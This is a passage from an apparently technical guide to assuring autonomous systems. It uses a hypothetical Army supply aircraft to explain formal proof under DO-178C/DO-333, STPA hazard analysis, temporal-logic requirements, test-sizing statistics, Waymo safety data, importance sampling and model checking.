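Engineers usually prove properties of source code, but the aircraft runs object code, so they also have to show that compilation preserves those properties. Airbus does this by analysing the object code its compiler produces, including the effects of the compiler's settings.

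The company must then run tests on the computer that will fly. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the main way of checking the object code. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, says some testing is always necessary, even with the most comprehensive use of formal methods. According to the slides, a company that used any testing to show that its executable code complied would also have to measure structural coverage in the conventional way, which reduces the savings from an incomplete proof.

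A company that uses a proof to verify object code still has to meet the same objectives for verifying that code. It also has to meet one more objective, among those for checking the verification itself. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group with no regulatory authority, explains this in its explanatory paper *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020).

### What proof has replaced in practice

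Airbus began before the new standard existed and had to agree its method with the certification authorities. Its engineers call the method unit proof, after the unit tests it replaces. An engineer states in logic what each small function must do, the function is written in C in a separate step, and a proof tool tries to show that the code does what the engineer specified. According to Moy and Ledinot, unit proof has replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

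Airbus continued to write its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it tested the integrated program, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. Unit proof still took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers could rerun the proofs when they maintained the software. Moy works on proof tools and his co-authors include an Airbus engineer, so they wanted the method to succeed, but they also had to satisfy the authorities, who had no such interest.

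Dassault-Aviation used proof experimentally on flight control software for its Falcon business jets, to check whether abnormal inputs could break any of several hundred assertions, mostly limits on the range of a number. One technique proved about 85% of them and another dealt with the rest. The work took about a person-month to set up and saved about a person-month at each software release. On those figures, Dassault would break even at the first release and be nine person-months ahead by the tenth, as long as the algorithms didn't change substantially.

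Dassault's experience is weaker evidence for cancelling tests, because the proofs mostly replaced manual work by engineers. The company had found that tests to show what happened when an internal assertion failed were expensive to design and inconclusive.

In 2012 NASA commissioned guidance on using the published supplement, DO-333, because it expected companies to need more help than the supplement alone provided. In the resulting report, *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller apply three kinds of formal method to the same flight guidance system and show what evidence each could provide to a certification authority. They don't attempt a complete certification.

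If the Army adopted these rules for the supply aircraft, the monitor's program would be a good candidate for proof. The landing network could not meet the second substitute for structural coverage, because nobody can specify the required answer for every picture. The Army would also need to decide in advance which trials the proof replaces. In its test strategy, it might accept a proof in place of 150 of the 200 fence flights, provided that the stopping distances in the other 50 stay within the limit the proof assumes. Without such an agreement, the company would pay for the proof and the testers would still fly all 200 flights.

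| Regime | Role of proof | What it may replace | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence, developmental testing (2025 guidebooks) | Evidence in an assurance case, beside test results | Nothing specified | Government testers who know the method |
| US defence, operational testing (Manual 5000.101) | None stated | Nothing specified | Nobody assigned |
| Pentagon research strategy of 2015 | Evidence built up during design | Part of the later testing, with no amount given | A certification board, then the official who decides on the programme |
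| IDA's proposed licences | One of several kinds of evidence for a limited licence | Depends on the argument for each licence | The licensing authority |
| Civil aviation (DO-178C with DO-333) | Can be the main evidence for many objectives | Some tests of the code against its requirements, but not tests on the target computer | The certification authority |

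## Decide what to prove, what to test and what to monitor

A company and its testers can replace 150 fence flights with a proof only if they know which part of R1 the proof covers. Whether the aircraft stays inside its fence depends on a program's arithmetic, how quickly the rotors can stop the aircraft and how accurate the position sensor is. No single method suits all three, so the team has to split each requirement into parts and choose a method for each. Before that, it needs some confidence that it has the right requirements.

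### Start from the accidents

Traditional hazard analysis mostly looks for parts that might break. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which nothing broke. On one airliner, software locked the thrust reversers until the aircraft had landed, because reversing thrust in the air is dangerous. The software detected a landing from the weight on the wheels and how fast they spun. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, so the software did not detect the landing and the pilots could not engage the reversers. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

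Leveson and Thomas teach system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. For the supply aircraft, it would run as follows.

1. List the losses that matter, such as an injured bystander, a wrecked aircraft or a patient without supplies. Then list the hazards that lead to them, such as flying outside the fence or running out of battery in the air.
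2. Draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The soldier gives the planner a destination, the planner steers the aircraft, and the monitor can overrule the planner. If the planner and the monitor share a position sensor, the drawing will show that one bad reading can mislead both.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, and turn each into a constraint on the design.
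4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. Jamming might shift the measured position, or a tailwind might lengthen the stopping distance.

Unsafe control actions come in four kinds. The monitor's "stop" command illustrates them all:

- The monitor doesn't give the command, and the aircraft crosses the fence.
- The monitor gives it at the wrong place, and the aircraft hovers just above the soldiers waiting to unload it.
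- The monitor gives it too late for the aircraft to stop in the distance left.
- The monitor cancels it before the aircraft has lost its speed, or maintains it until the battery is flat.

The late command leads to the constraint that the monitor must order a stop while the distance to the fence still exceeds the stopping distance. The flat battery leads to a second constraint, that the aircraft must land while it still has enough charge to do so. A team that started from R1 alone could easily have missed the second constraint, because R1 doesn't mention the battery.

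The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had gone through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun flight tests. The experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. They found that even the manoeuvre for safely returning control to a human might be unsafe. Fresh experts would probably have found some of these problems with any method, so the result is better evidence against relying on the mandatory processes than for STPA in particular.

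Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident causes that older methods found, plus others, at lower cost. They are not neutral, since STPA is their own method. The Department of Defense notes that the quality of the results varies widely with who does the analysis, and that STPA doesn't directly produce probabilities. An analyst can use it to identify a strong tailwind as a danger, but someone still has to measure how often such winds occur.

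### Turn a sentence into a formula

STPA produces constraints in English, and a proof needs a formal specification. Engineers often write these in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. R1, "the aircraft never leaves a fenced area", becomes:

H(distance > 0)

H stands for "historically", and distance is the number of metres to the fence, positive inside it. The formula means "at every moment so far, the distance to the fence has been greater than zero".

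To write even this short formula, the team must decide whether it means the measured distance or the real one. The monitor's program has only the measured distance. If the sensor is wrong by 8 metres, the measured distance can stay positive while the aircraft is outside the fence. To prove anything about the real distance, the team must assume a maximum position error.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) makes this translation easier. Engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English, naming a component and what it "shall" satisfy, with an optional condition and timing. FRET converts the sentence into temporal logic and produces an explanation and a diagram so that engineers can check the meaning.

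### An inspection rover with 28 requirements

*Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) describes using FRET on an autonomous rover that looks for hot spots on an indoor grid, avoids obstacles and recharges itself. Four formal methods specialists developed the rover as a case study, so they did not have to work with a contractor or meet a delivery date.

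They identified 25 hazards, using an older method than STPA. The two main ones were losing the rover and finishing before it had visited every hot spot. From these they derived three requirements for the whole rover: it must not run out of battery, must not hit an obstacle and must visit every hot spot it can reach. More detailed requirements for components brought the total to 28.

The team wrote all 28 in FRET's restricted English. Seven needed the phrase "for all", as in "for all hot spots". FRET did not support that phrase, so the team used placeholders and filled them in after the conversion.

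Most of the original sentences looked straightforward, but on closer study many raised questions about what exactly they meant. One required the rover to choose the charging station as its next destination whenever the recharge flag is set to true. FRET's version was:

H((recharge & (Y(!recharge) | FTP)) ⇒ (goal = chargePosition))

Y means "at the previous moment", FTP means "this is the first moment", and the symbols &, |, ! and ⇒ mean "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The formula means "at every moment so far, if the recharge flag is true, and either it was false at the previous moment or this is the first moment, then the goal is the charging station".

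The English sentence could mean that the rule applies for as long as the flag is true, but the formula applies the rule only at the moment the flag becomes true. A rover could satisfy the formula by choosing the charging station and then switching to a hot spot one step later, while the flag is still true. An engineer worried about a flat battery would probably want the stricter reading, H(recharge ⇒ goal = chargePosition).

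Bourbouh and colleagues then divided the requirements among several tools. The model checker Kind 2 took less than 20 seconds to prove that the rover would not run out of battery, provided that two of its components met their own requirements. Proving that the rover would visit every hot spot took minutes on a 3×3 grid and hours on a 4×4 grid. On larger grids, Kind 2 had not finished after several days.

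The team could not prove that the whole rover avoids collisions, because it had no model of the vision component. The team used Event-B, a method based on set theory, to prove that the planner never produces a route through a known obstacle. No tool could prove that the rover's actual position matches its position according to the software, although everything else depended on that. The team left this requirement to physical testing and suggested that formulas of this kind could also become run-time monitors.

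The team put all the results into an assurance case, built with a NASA program called AdvoCATE. Where no automatic check existed, people had to check by hand that the versions in the different tools described the same rover. The team also changed the design to suit the tools, for example by replacing grid coordinates with single numbers, which the tools handled more easily.

Other projects have also formalised most of their requirements. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) review the rover and three other projects in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*. They formalised all 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, and 121 of 142 for a lung ventilator. For an aircraft engine controller, an industrial partner supplied 14 requirements in English, which grew to 42 as the team talked to the engineers and read their test cases. A programme that plans for one formula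 per English requirement may therefore plan for far too few.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that human experts still do most of this translation in industry, and proposes using language models to break sentences into parts before converting them. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six language models on 15 requirements and paired the formulas with explanations for non-experts. Such tools should make formulas easier to write. But if a sentence has two meanings, the model can only guess which one the engineers want, so somebody who knows the rover still has to choose.

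### Questions that settle the choice

Once the team has its constraints, five questions help it to choose a method for each.

To prove that a system meets a requirement, the team must be able to state the requirement exactly. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, did this for a helicopter pilot's decision to land in an unprepared zone. Costello reduced the decision to eight assessments with 256 possible combinations of results, and analysed the specification with a theorem prover. One rule rejects a landing zone if the wind or the elevation is outside the limits. Perception is much harder to specify. Middleton (2021), in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, asks how anyone can write accurate requirements for it when the possible surroundings, threats and deceptions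 are infinite.

The decision depends partly on whether engineers can model the responsible part faithfully. They can model the fence monitor's program almost perfectly, and the rotors well enough if they measure the stopping distance, but they have no comparable model of how tall grass appears in camera images. Costello also analysed flight tests of an autonomous helicopter making such landings. The helicopter succeeded in controlled conditions but failed in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. A proof about the eight assessments could not have predicted those failures if their causes were not among the eight.

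Whether to test a requirement by sampling depends partly on how rare and how dangerous its failures are. The supply aircraft's planner heads for the fence in at most 1 flight in 1,000, so a monitor that failed in 1 of every 1,000 such encounters would let the aircraft escape at most about once in a million flights. Testers can stage encounters at the fence, but they would need thousands to measure the monitor's failure rate. R2 allows 1 bad choice in 100, so sampling is practical, and testers can use pictures or empty fields instead of risking people.

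When the outcome depends on people, trials with users are needed, because only they can show how a tired soldier reads the screen. When it depends on an adversary, sampling is harder because, as Middleton points out, enemy tactics are neither static nor predictable. A proof can cover every kind of jamming that shifts the measured position by up to 8 metres, but an enemy who can shift it further will do so, and the proof does not cover that case. The Department of Defense recommends testing against simulated adversaries, but warns that the testers' assumptions about them may be unrealistic.

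A monitor needs something it can measure to detect a breach, enough warning to act and a safe fallback. If it has all three, the team can prove that the monitor is correct and doesn't have to prove anything about the learned planner, which is much more complex.

Proof suits requirements that the team can state exactly and assign to a part it can model. Sampling suits requirements that allow a measurable failure rate or depend on people. A monitor suits a part that the team can't model, if the monitor can catch that part's mistakes in time. If a failure is too rare to sample and the team can neither prove its absence nor detect it in time, the team has to change the design or narrow the operating conditions, for example by banning flights near a school.

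### Sort the supply aircraft's requirements

| | R1: stay inside the fence | R2: avoid obstructed landing sites | R3: deliver usefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team state it exactly? | Yes, as a distance | Only in part, because tall grass is hard to classify | No, the medics have to judge |
| Can engineers model the responsible part? | Yes for the monitor's program; within measured limits for the rotors and sensor | No, it is a neural network | No, it includes soldiers and weather |
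| Is failure too rare or dangerous to sample? | Yes | No | No |
| Do people or an enemy affect the outcome? | Yes, through jamming | Yes, through camouflage | Yes, throughout |
| Can a component detect a breach in time? | Yes, if the measured position is good enough | Sometimes: a range sensor might detect a wall but miss a wire | It can predict a late arrival but can't make up the time |
| What to prove | The monitor always orders a stop in time | The aircraft never lands on a site that the network has marked as obstructed | Nothing about usefulness |
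| What to test | Stopping distance, position error and staged encounters at the fence | The network's choices on a fair sample of sites | Deliveries in a field exercise, with jamming and bad weather |
| What to monitor | Distance to the fence | The shape of the ground during descent | Battery charge and expected arrival time |

Each requirement needs more than one method, even R1, the best candidate for proof. The proof about the monitor is of little use if jamming can move the measured position by 50 metres, so the testers' measurements of position error matter as much as the proof. For R2, the proof covers the program that acts on the network's output but not the output itself.

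### Easy proofs and permissive specifications

Teams are tempted to prove whatever their tools can handle. Farrell and colleagues describe a 2022 verification competition that used part of the grasping arm's vision software. The program thins out a three-dimensional image made of points while keeping its overall shape. Contestants had to prove that the program makes no memory errors, always finishes, and produces output that is no larger than the input, stays within the same range, and is a correct thinned version of the image.

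The best teams scored two out of five, mostly by working on memory errors and whether the program finishes. Nobody proved the last two properties. A program could satisfy the first three by deleting every point, but the arm would then be unable to see its surroundings.

The supply aircraft's engineers could make the same mistake by proving that the monitor never divides by zero and always returns an answer. Both properties are worth proving, but a monitor that always returned "carry on" would satisfy them. Counting proved formulas won't reveal this problem. The team should instead go through the hazards from STPA and check what evidence it has that each one is controlled.

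A specification can also permit the accident it was meant to prevent. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected the false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A proof that the engines stop whenever the leg sensors report a landing would have been valid, and the lander would still have crashed.

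A formula that is too narrow can leave a similar gap. The Department of Defense also considers forbidding its example robot arm from touching any object on a list, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. One formula for the rocket-stage project required that the spacecraft and its target never have the same position. If "position" means the centre of each, the two could collide while their centres were still metres apart.

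R1 has a similar gap. A monitor could hold the aircraft at the fence until its battery ran out and still satisfy R1, as long as the aircraft crashed inside the fence. Before starting a proof, the team should try to describe an accident that satisfies the formula. It can also run the formulas as monitors during trials. Farrell and colleagues did this with the grasping arm, in simulation and on a physical test bed, and found and corrected errors in the requirements.

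## Design and size the sampled tests

The testers need to try the supply aircraft's landing network on a fair sample of sites and its planner on a fair sample of flights. Each live landing needs a field, a crew and perhaps 20 minutes, so they will want to fly no more than they have to. For a requirement such as R2, which allows 1 bad choice in 100, they can calculate how many landings they need.

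### Trials without a failure

If each landing fails with probability p, then n independent landings all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A network that picks an obstructed site 1 time in 100 will complete 10 landings without a mistake about 90% of the time, so 10 good landings are poor evidence that the failure probability is lower than that. It will complete 299 without a mistake with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. Testers who see 299 good landings and no failures can therefore rule out a failure probability of 1 in 100 or more with 95% confidence.

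In general, n trials without a failure support a failure probability below p at confidence C when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). At 95% confidence, R2 needs 299 landings, and showing that the planner heads towards the fence in at most 1 flight in 1,000 takes 2,995 flights. At this confidence, 3/p is a good approximation because ln 0.05 is close to −3.

The 95% means that a network that breaks R2 has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this network meets R2. To calculate that probability, the testers would also have to estimate what it was before the first landing.

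Even a good network can easily fail this test. One that fails on 1 landing in 200, half the failure rate R2 allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 landings without a failure. At 1 failure in 1,000, the chance is still only 74%. To be confident of passing, a company needs either a network far better than the requirement or a test plan that allows some failures.

### What one failure does

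A plan that allows failures needs more trials, and the binomial formula gives the number. If the plan allows one bad landing, R2 needs 473 landings instead of 299, and if it allows two, R2 needs 628. For the planner, allowing one approach to the fence raises the number of flights from 2,995 to 4,742. Testers who planned 299 landings, saw one failure and stopped could claim only that the network fails less than about 1.6 times in 100.

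The testers should choose the number of failures they will allow before they start. If one of the first 299 landings fails and they fly another 174 without a failure, reporting one failure in 473 would not be quite honest, because the network would have had two chances to pass. A network that fails exactly 1 time in 100 would pass on the first attempt 5% of the time and on the second another 2.6%, so the real confidence is about 92%.

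If the engineers repair the fault, the count goes back to zero, at least in principle, because the earlier landings were evidence about the old network.

### When the rule holds

The trials must be independent. Suppose the testers make 10 landings at each of 30 sites, and the network gives the same output at a site on every visit. The 300 landings then provide only 30 separate pieces of evidence. Thirty trials without a failure support a failure probability below about 9.5 in 100, which falls far short of R2. Real repeat visits would differ a little in light and wind, so the effective number of trials would be between 30 and 300. Testers can avoid most of the problem by using more sites.

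The trials must also match real use. Suppose the network picks an obstructed site in 5% of night landings and 0.1% of day landings. If a tenth of landings are at night, the overall rate is about 0.6%, and the network meets R2. A unit that flies 60% of its missions at night would have a rate of about 3%. Testers can recalculate the total for a new unit only if they have recorded the rate for each condition.

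The system must not change during the test or afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) limits its results on failure-free driving to periods between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings, and warns that failures may be correlated. A company that updates its software every week would have to complete all 299 landings within a week, or argue that an update could not have affected the landing network.

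Finally, the testers need to survey each site themselves, which may take longer than the landing, because some failures don't affect the landing. If the network picks a site with a wire across it and the aircraft happens to miss the wire, the landing looks perfect but still counts as a failure under R2.

### Failure rates too low to test

R1 is much harder to sample, because the aircraft escapes only if the planner heads for the fence and the monitor then fails. Showing directly that this happens less than once in a million flights would take about 3 million flights without an escape. At 20 minutes each, those flights would take one aircraft 114 years of continuous flying, or 100 aircraft a little over a year.

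The testers can do better by measuring the planner and the monitor separately. If 2,995 ordinary flights and 2,995 staged encounters at the fence all finish without failure, multiplying the two limits of 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in a million, with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. But the staged encounters must resemble those the planner would cause. If the planner usually heads for the fence because of a bad position reading, and the monitor uses the same reading, staged encounters with a healthy sensor would make the monitor look much better than it is.

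Airliners and nuclear plants need even lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion 10-hour missions. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years for the first failure. Even then, one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. The calculation treats the software as a black box and assumes that its probability of failure is the same for every input. Butler and Finelli argue that testing would take even longer if the probability varied over a mission.

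Butler and Finelli also looked at reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate of a repaired program from how quickly earlier versions failed. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one repair to less than 1 in 1,000 after six. They extended the trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Even if the trend held that far, finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed.

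Software that makes few decisions is an exception. Flight control software handles about 10 inputs a second, and at a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure is over a million years. If it handled one input a day, the wait at the same test speed would be 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli thought this was of little use for real-time systems, because nobody can slow their inputs down. The supply aircraft's landing network is a partial exception, since it makes one important decision per flight and can classify thousands of stored pictures in an hour. The exception doesn't cover the fence monitor, which has to check its distance continuously.

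*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the failure-free rule to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a similar claim about injuries would take about 4 million miles without one.

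Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, wrote that the argument is straightforward classical statistics if the car and the way people use it stay the same, in reply to a member of a safety mailing list who had called the assumptions simplistic. Assuming that nothing changes probably makes their estimates of the driving needed too low, if anything, because a developer who changes the car halfway through testing loses some of the earlier evidence.

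### What Waymo's miles show

In 2015 Google's test fleet, the largest that Kalra and Paddock discussed, had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, very close to the distance Kalra and Paddock had calculated.

The cars had about 180 crashes in which anyone reported an injury. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas, an 82% reduction. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the cars had 3, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. The reductions range from 97% for single-vehicle crashes to 48% for rear-end crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, including those in which another driver brakes too late behind its car, which the car can't prevent by driving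 well.

In a September 2026 statement, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number depends on the estimated crash rate for human drivers, which Waymo raised to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction relative to human drivers would still be about 74%.

An independent comparison gives similar results. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) adds that they had 81% fewer injury crashes. Results by city ranged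 from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study includes only 64 driverless crashes, so the city results are much less certain than the total.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. It does not complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires no deaths and an unchanged car. Waymo combines results from many software releases, and it doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough to detect a difference in the death rate. At the 2013 national rate for human drivers, only about three people would have died over that distance.

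The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven far less. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from them. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrective changes. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not have affected its crash figures even if those had included freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software changes constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven in the past.

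Service data also arrive after the decision to put the vehicle into service. Waymo uses its crash figures to check earlier safety decisions and has a separate process for approving each new release. The Army's testers have no service data for a new supply aircraft, so they have to learn as much as they can from each trial.

### Choosing trials that reveal weaknesses

Engineers often vary one condition at a time, which wastes flights. Suppose testers want to know how darkness, strong wind, a gravel surface and a heavy load affect the distance between the chosen and actual landing spots. In a designed experiment, they fly all 16 combinations once. For each condition, they can then compare the 8 flights that had it with the 8 that didn't. To make four comparisons of the same size by changing one condition at a time, they would need 8 flights in ordinary conditions and 8 for each change, or 40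 in all.

The designed experiment can also reveal interactions. If the aircraft lands accurately in the dark or in strong wind alone but badly in both together, the 40 flights would miss the problem because none of them combines the two. The Department of Defense recommends designed experiments, among other scientific test techniques, for autonomous systems.

Half the flights in this experiment are in the dark, but perhaps only a tenth of real missions are, so the share of bad landings does not estimate the failure rate in service. To estimate that rate, the testers would have to fit a statistical model to the results and weight each condition by how often it occurs in real missions. Sixteen flights are far too few to do this for a rare failure.

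Combinatorial testing covers many more conditions but asks less about each. With 30 two-state conditions there are over a billion combinations, but only 1,740 ways to set two of the conditions, such as dark and wet. Eight trials can include all of these:

1. In the first trial, switch every condition off.
2. For each condition, pick four of the other seven trials and switch it on in those. There are 35 ways to pick four trials out of seven, so each of the 30 conditions can have a different four.
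3. Take any two conditions. Both are off in the first trial. Two sets of four out of seven must overlap, so both are on in at least one trial. The sets also differ, so each condition is on at least once while the other is off.

If a particular pair of conditions always makes the aircraft fail, at least one of the eight trials will show it. The trials may miss a failure that needs three conditions or that occurs only intermittently. Eight trials without a failure also provide almost no information about the failure rate. Even if the testers had drawn the trials at random, the failure-free rule would support only the claim that the failure probability is below 31%.

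Adaptive search uses the result of each trial to choose the next. Suppose the simulated aircraft lands safely in a crosswind of 8 metres a second and drifts into a wall at 16. The testers try 12, then 14 if the aircraft lands safely or 10 if it hits the wall. After five runs chosen this way, they know the limit to within a quarter of a metre per second. Software can search many conditions at once by moving towards the combinations that bring the aircraft closest to the wall.

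Searching for failures finds them quickly, but 40 failures in 200 runs doesn't necessarily mean the aircraft will fail on one flight in five, because the search favors conditions likely to cause failure. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. It may have concentrated on one set of difficult conditions and never tried a worse one, such as a light wind with the sun directly behind the wall. Engineers can still use the failures to decide what to repair, and testers can use them to decide which conditions need more runs.

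### Measuring rare failures in simulation

Once the testers know which conditions are dangerous, they can use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. They simulate the dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation, then give those results less weight to compensate.

Suppose strong gusts occur on 1% of flights and the aircraft hits something on 20% of gusty flights. If it never hits anything in calm air, the true failure probability is 0.01 × 0.2, or 2 in 1,000. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 flights would contain about 10 gusty flights and 2 failures, though by chance it could easily contain no failures or 4. If the testers instead put gusts in half the flights, they get about 500 gusty flights and 100 failures. Since gusts are 50 times as common in this simulation as in reality, each failure counts as one fiftieth of a failure, and the estimate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000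 = 0.002. The typical error falls from about 70% of the true probability to about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need about 55,000 flights to be as accurate.

The method depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the aircraft also fails on 1 calm flight in 2,000. The 500 calm runs would probably contain no such failure, and the testers would miss a fifth of the true rate without knowing it. If one did occur, it would carry a weight of nearly 2 and roughly double the estimate. The method also depends on the figure of 1% for flights with gusts. If gusts occur on 3% of flights where the soldiers work, the failure rate there is three times as high.

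With statistical model checking, the sampling method in Edmonson and Chaki's survey of formal methods, testers can judge each run against a formal specification. For R1 they could use H(distance > 0), which means the aircraft has always been inside the fence. Software simulates a flight, checks the formula at every moment and records whether it held throughout. The simulation includes the aircraft's true position, so the formula can use the real distance to the fence, which the monitor on a real aircraft can only estimate.

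The number of runs depends on the precision the testers want, not on the size of the model. A standard formula gives ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs, to estimate a probability to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence. Estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.8 million runs. These numbers are sufficient whatever the true probability is, and fewer runs are often enough when failures are rare.

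Testers who only want to decide whether to accept the system can use a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Say they want to accept a landing network that fails 1 time in 1,000 and reject one that fails 1 time in 100, with about a 5% chance of error in each case. They accept it after 326 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 254 runs to that total. If a second failure occurs within the first 185 runs, they reject the network. Because the plan fixes in advance how many runs each failure adds, the testers can extend the test without weakening its conclusion.

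Importance sampling and statistical model checking both produce failure rates, and testers can combine them. But each run covers only a flight of limited length.

### Checking the simulation against live trials

Simulation estimates the failure rate of the simulated aircraft, which may differ from that of the real one. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't make the model more accurate. If the simulated rotors respond slightly faster than the real ones, a million simulated flights will all contain that error.

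A small error in the model can cause a large error in the estimated failure rate. Suppose the aircraft drifts downwind as it lands and hits an obstacle if it drifts more than 2 metres. In simulation, the drift is normally distributed with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so about 2.3% of landings end in a collision. If the real mean is 1.5 metres, with the same standard deviation, the figure is about 16%, roughly seven times as high.

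The testers can check the simulation with fewer live landings if they compare quantities that every flight produces, such as drift, touchdown speed and the time the network takes to choose a site, rather than failure rates. Confirming a failure rate of 1 in 100 would take hundreds of live landings, which the simulation was meant to avoid. With 30 live landings in the example, the average drift would be accurate to about 0.1 metres, so a half-metre error in the simulated drift would be obvious. The testers should set the conditions in the simulation to match those of each live flight and, as with the landing network's test pictures, keep some flights back from the engineers who adjust the model.

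A simulation that agrees with live flights in ordinary conditions won't necessarily agree with them in extreme ones. A model may predict drift very well in winds of 5 metres per second but badly at 15, where the rotors are near their limit. Some live flights should therefore take place in the conditions that produce most of the simulated failures, as far as safety allows.

The Department of Defense also recommends live, virtual and constructive testing, which mixes real equipment with simulated equipment and people. For example, the real aircraft could fly over an empty field while a computer adds a wall to its camera images. The wind, rotors and delays would be real, but hitting the virtual wall would not damage the aircraft. Because the image of the wall would be artificial, this tests the aircraft's response to a wall better than the network's ability to recognise one.

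Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, and put a simulated Waymo car in the place of one of the drivers. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo also reports that its cars on real streets around Phoenix have had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had.

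The two results agree in direction, but the street result is too imprecise to confirm the simulation. It is based on about 1 serious crash where human drivers would have had 9 or 10, and with so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The simulation also counts only the past crashes that the car would have avoided, whereas the street data include any new crashes it causes. Reconstructed human crashes can't reveal situations that people usually handle well and the software handles badly, and a closed freeway lane may be one such situation.

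## Carry out the formal verification

Three million flights without an escape would only put an upper bound on how often the supply aircraft leaves its fenced area (R1). Engineers need a proof to show that the monitor always orders a stop in time. They can choose from several techniques, which differ in what people have to supply, how much of the work a computer does and how large a system each technique can handle.

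### Model checking for decision logic

A model checker needs a list of the states a system can be in, the possible steps between them, and a formal specification. It starts from the initial state and follows every possible step from every state it finds, until it finds no new ones. If all the states satisfy the specification, the engineers have a proof. Otherwise the tool prints a sequence of steps that leads to a state that violates it.

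Suppose the supply aircraft has three modes. Normally the planner flies it. When the fence is near, the monitor takes over and stops the aircraft, and when the battery is low, an emergency program takes over and flies to the nearest landing site. With two facts that can each be true or false (the fence is near, the battery is low), the model has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The specification is that the monitor has control whenever the fence is near. A model checker would find this counterexample at once:

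1. The aircraft approaches the fence, and the monitor takes over.
2. The battery runs low, and the emergency program takes over from the monitor.

If the nearest landing site is on the other side of the fence, the aircraft then flies across it. Each takeover rule is sensible on its own, and testers could easily miss the fault because few flights reach the fence with a low battery.

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) divides formal verification into four steps: modeling the system's surroundings, writing the specification, modeling the system itself, and running the checker. Engineers often have to return to an earlier step because the model of the surroundings lacks a constraint that the program relies on or because the system model is too big to check. Draper also built a tool that extracts the system model from a C program, so that the result applies to the actual code. Using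 this kind of model, its engineers proved that a program for blinking two lights works correctly. The small scale of this example suggests how much detail real code contains.

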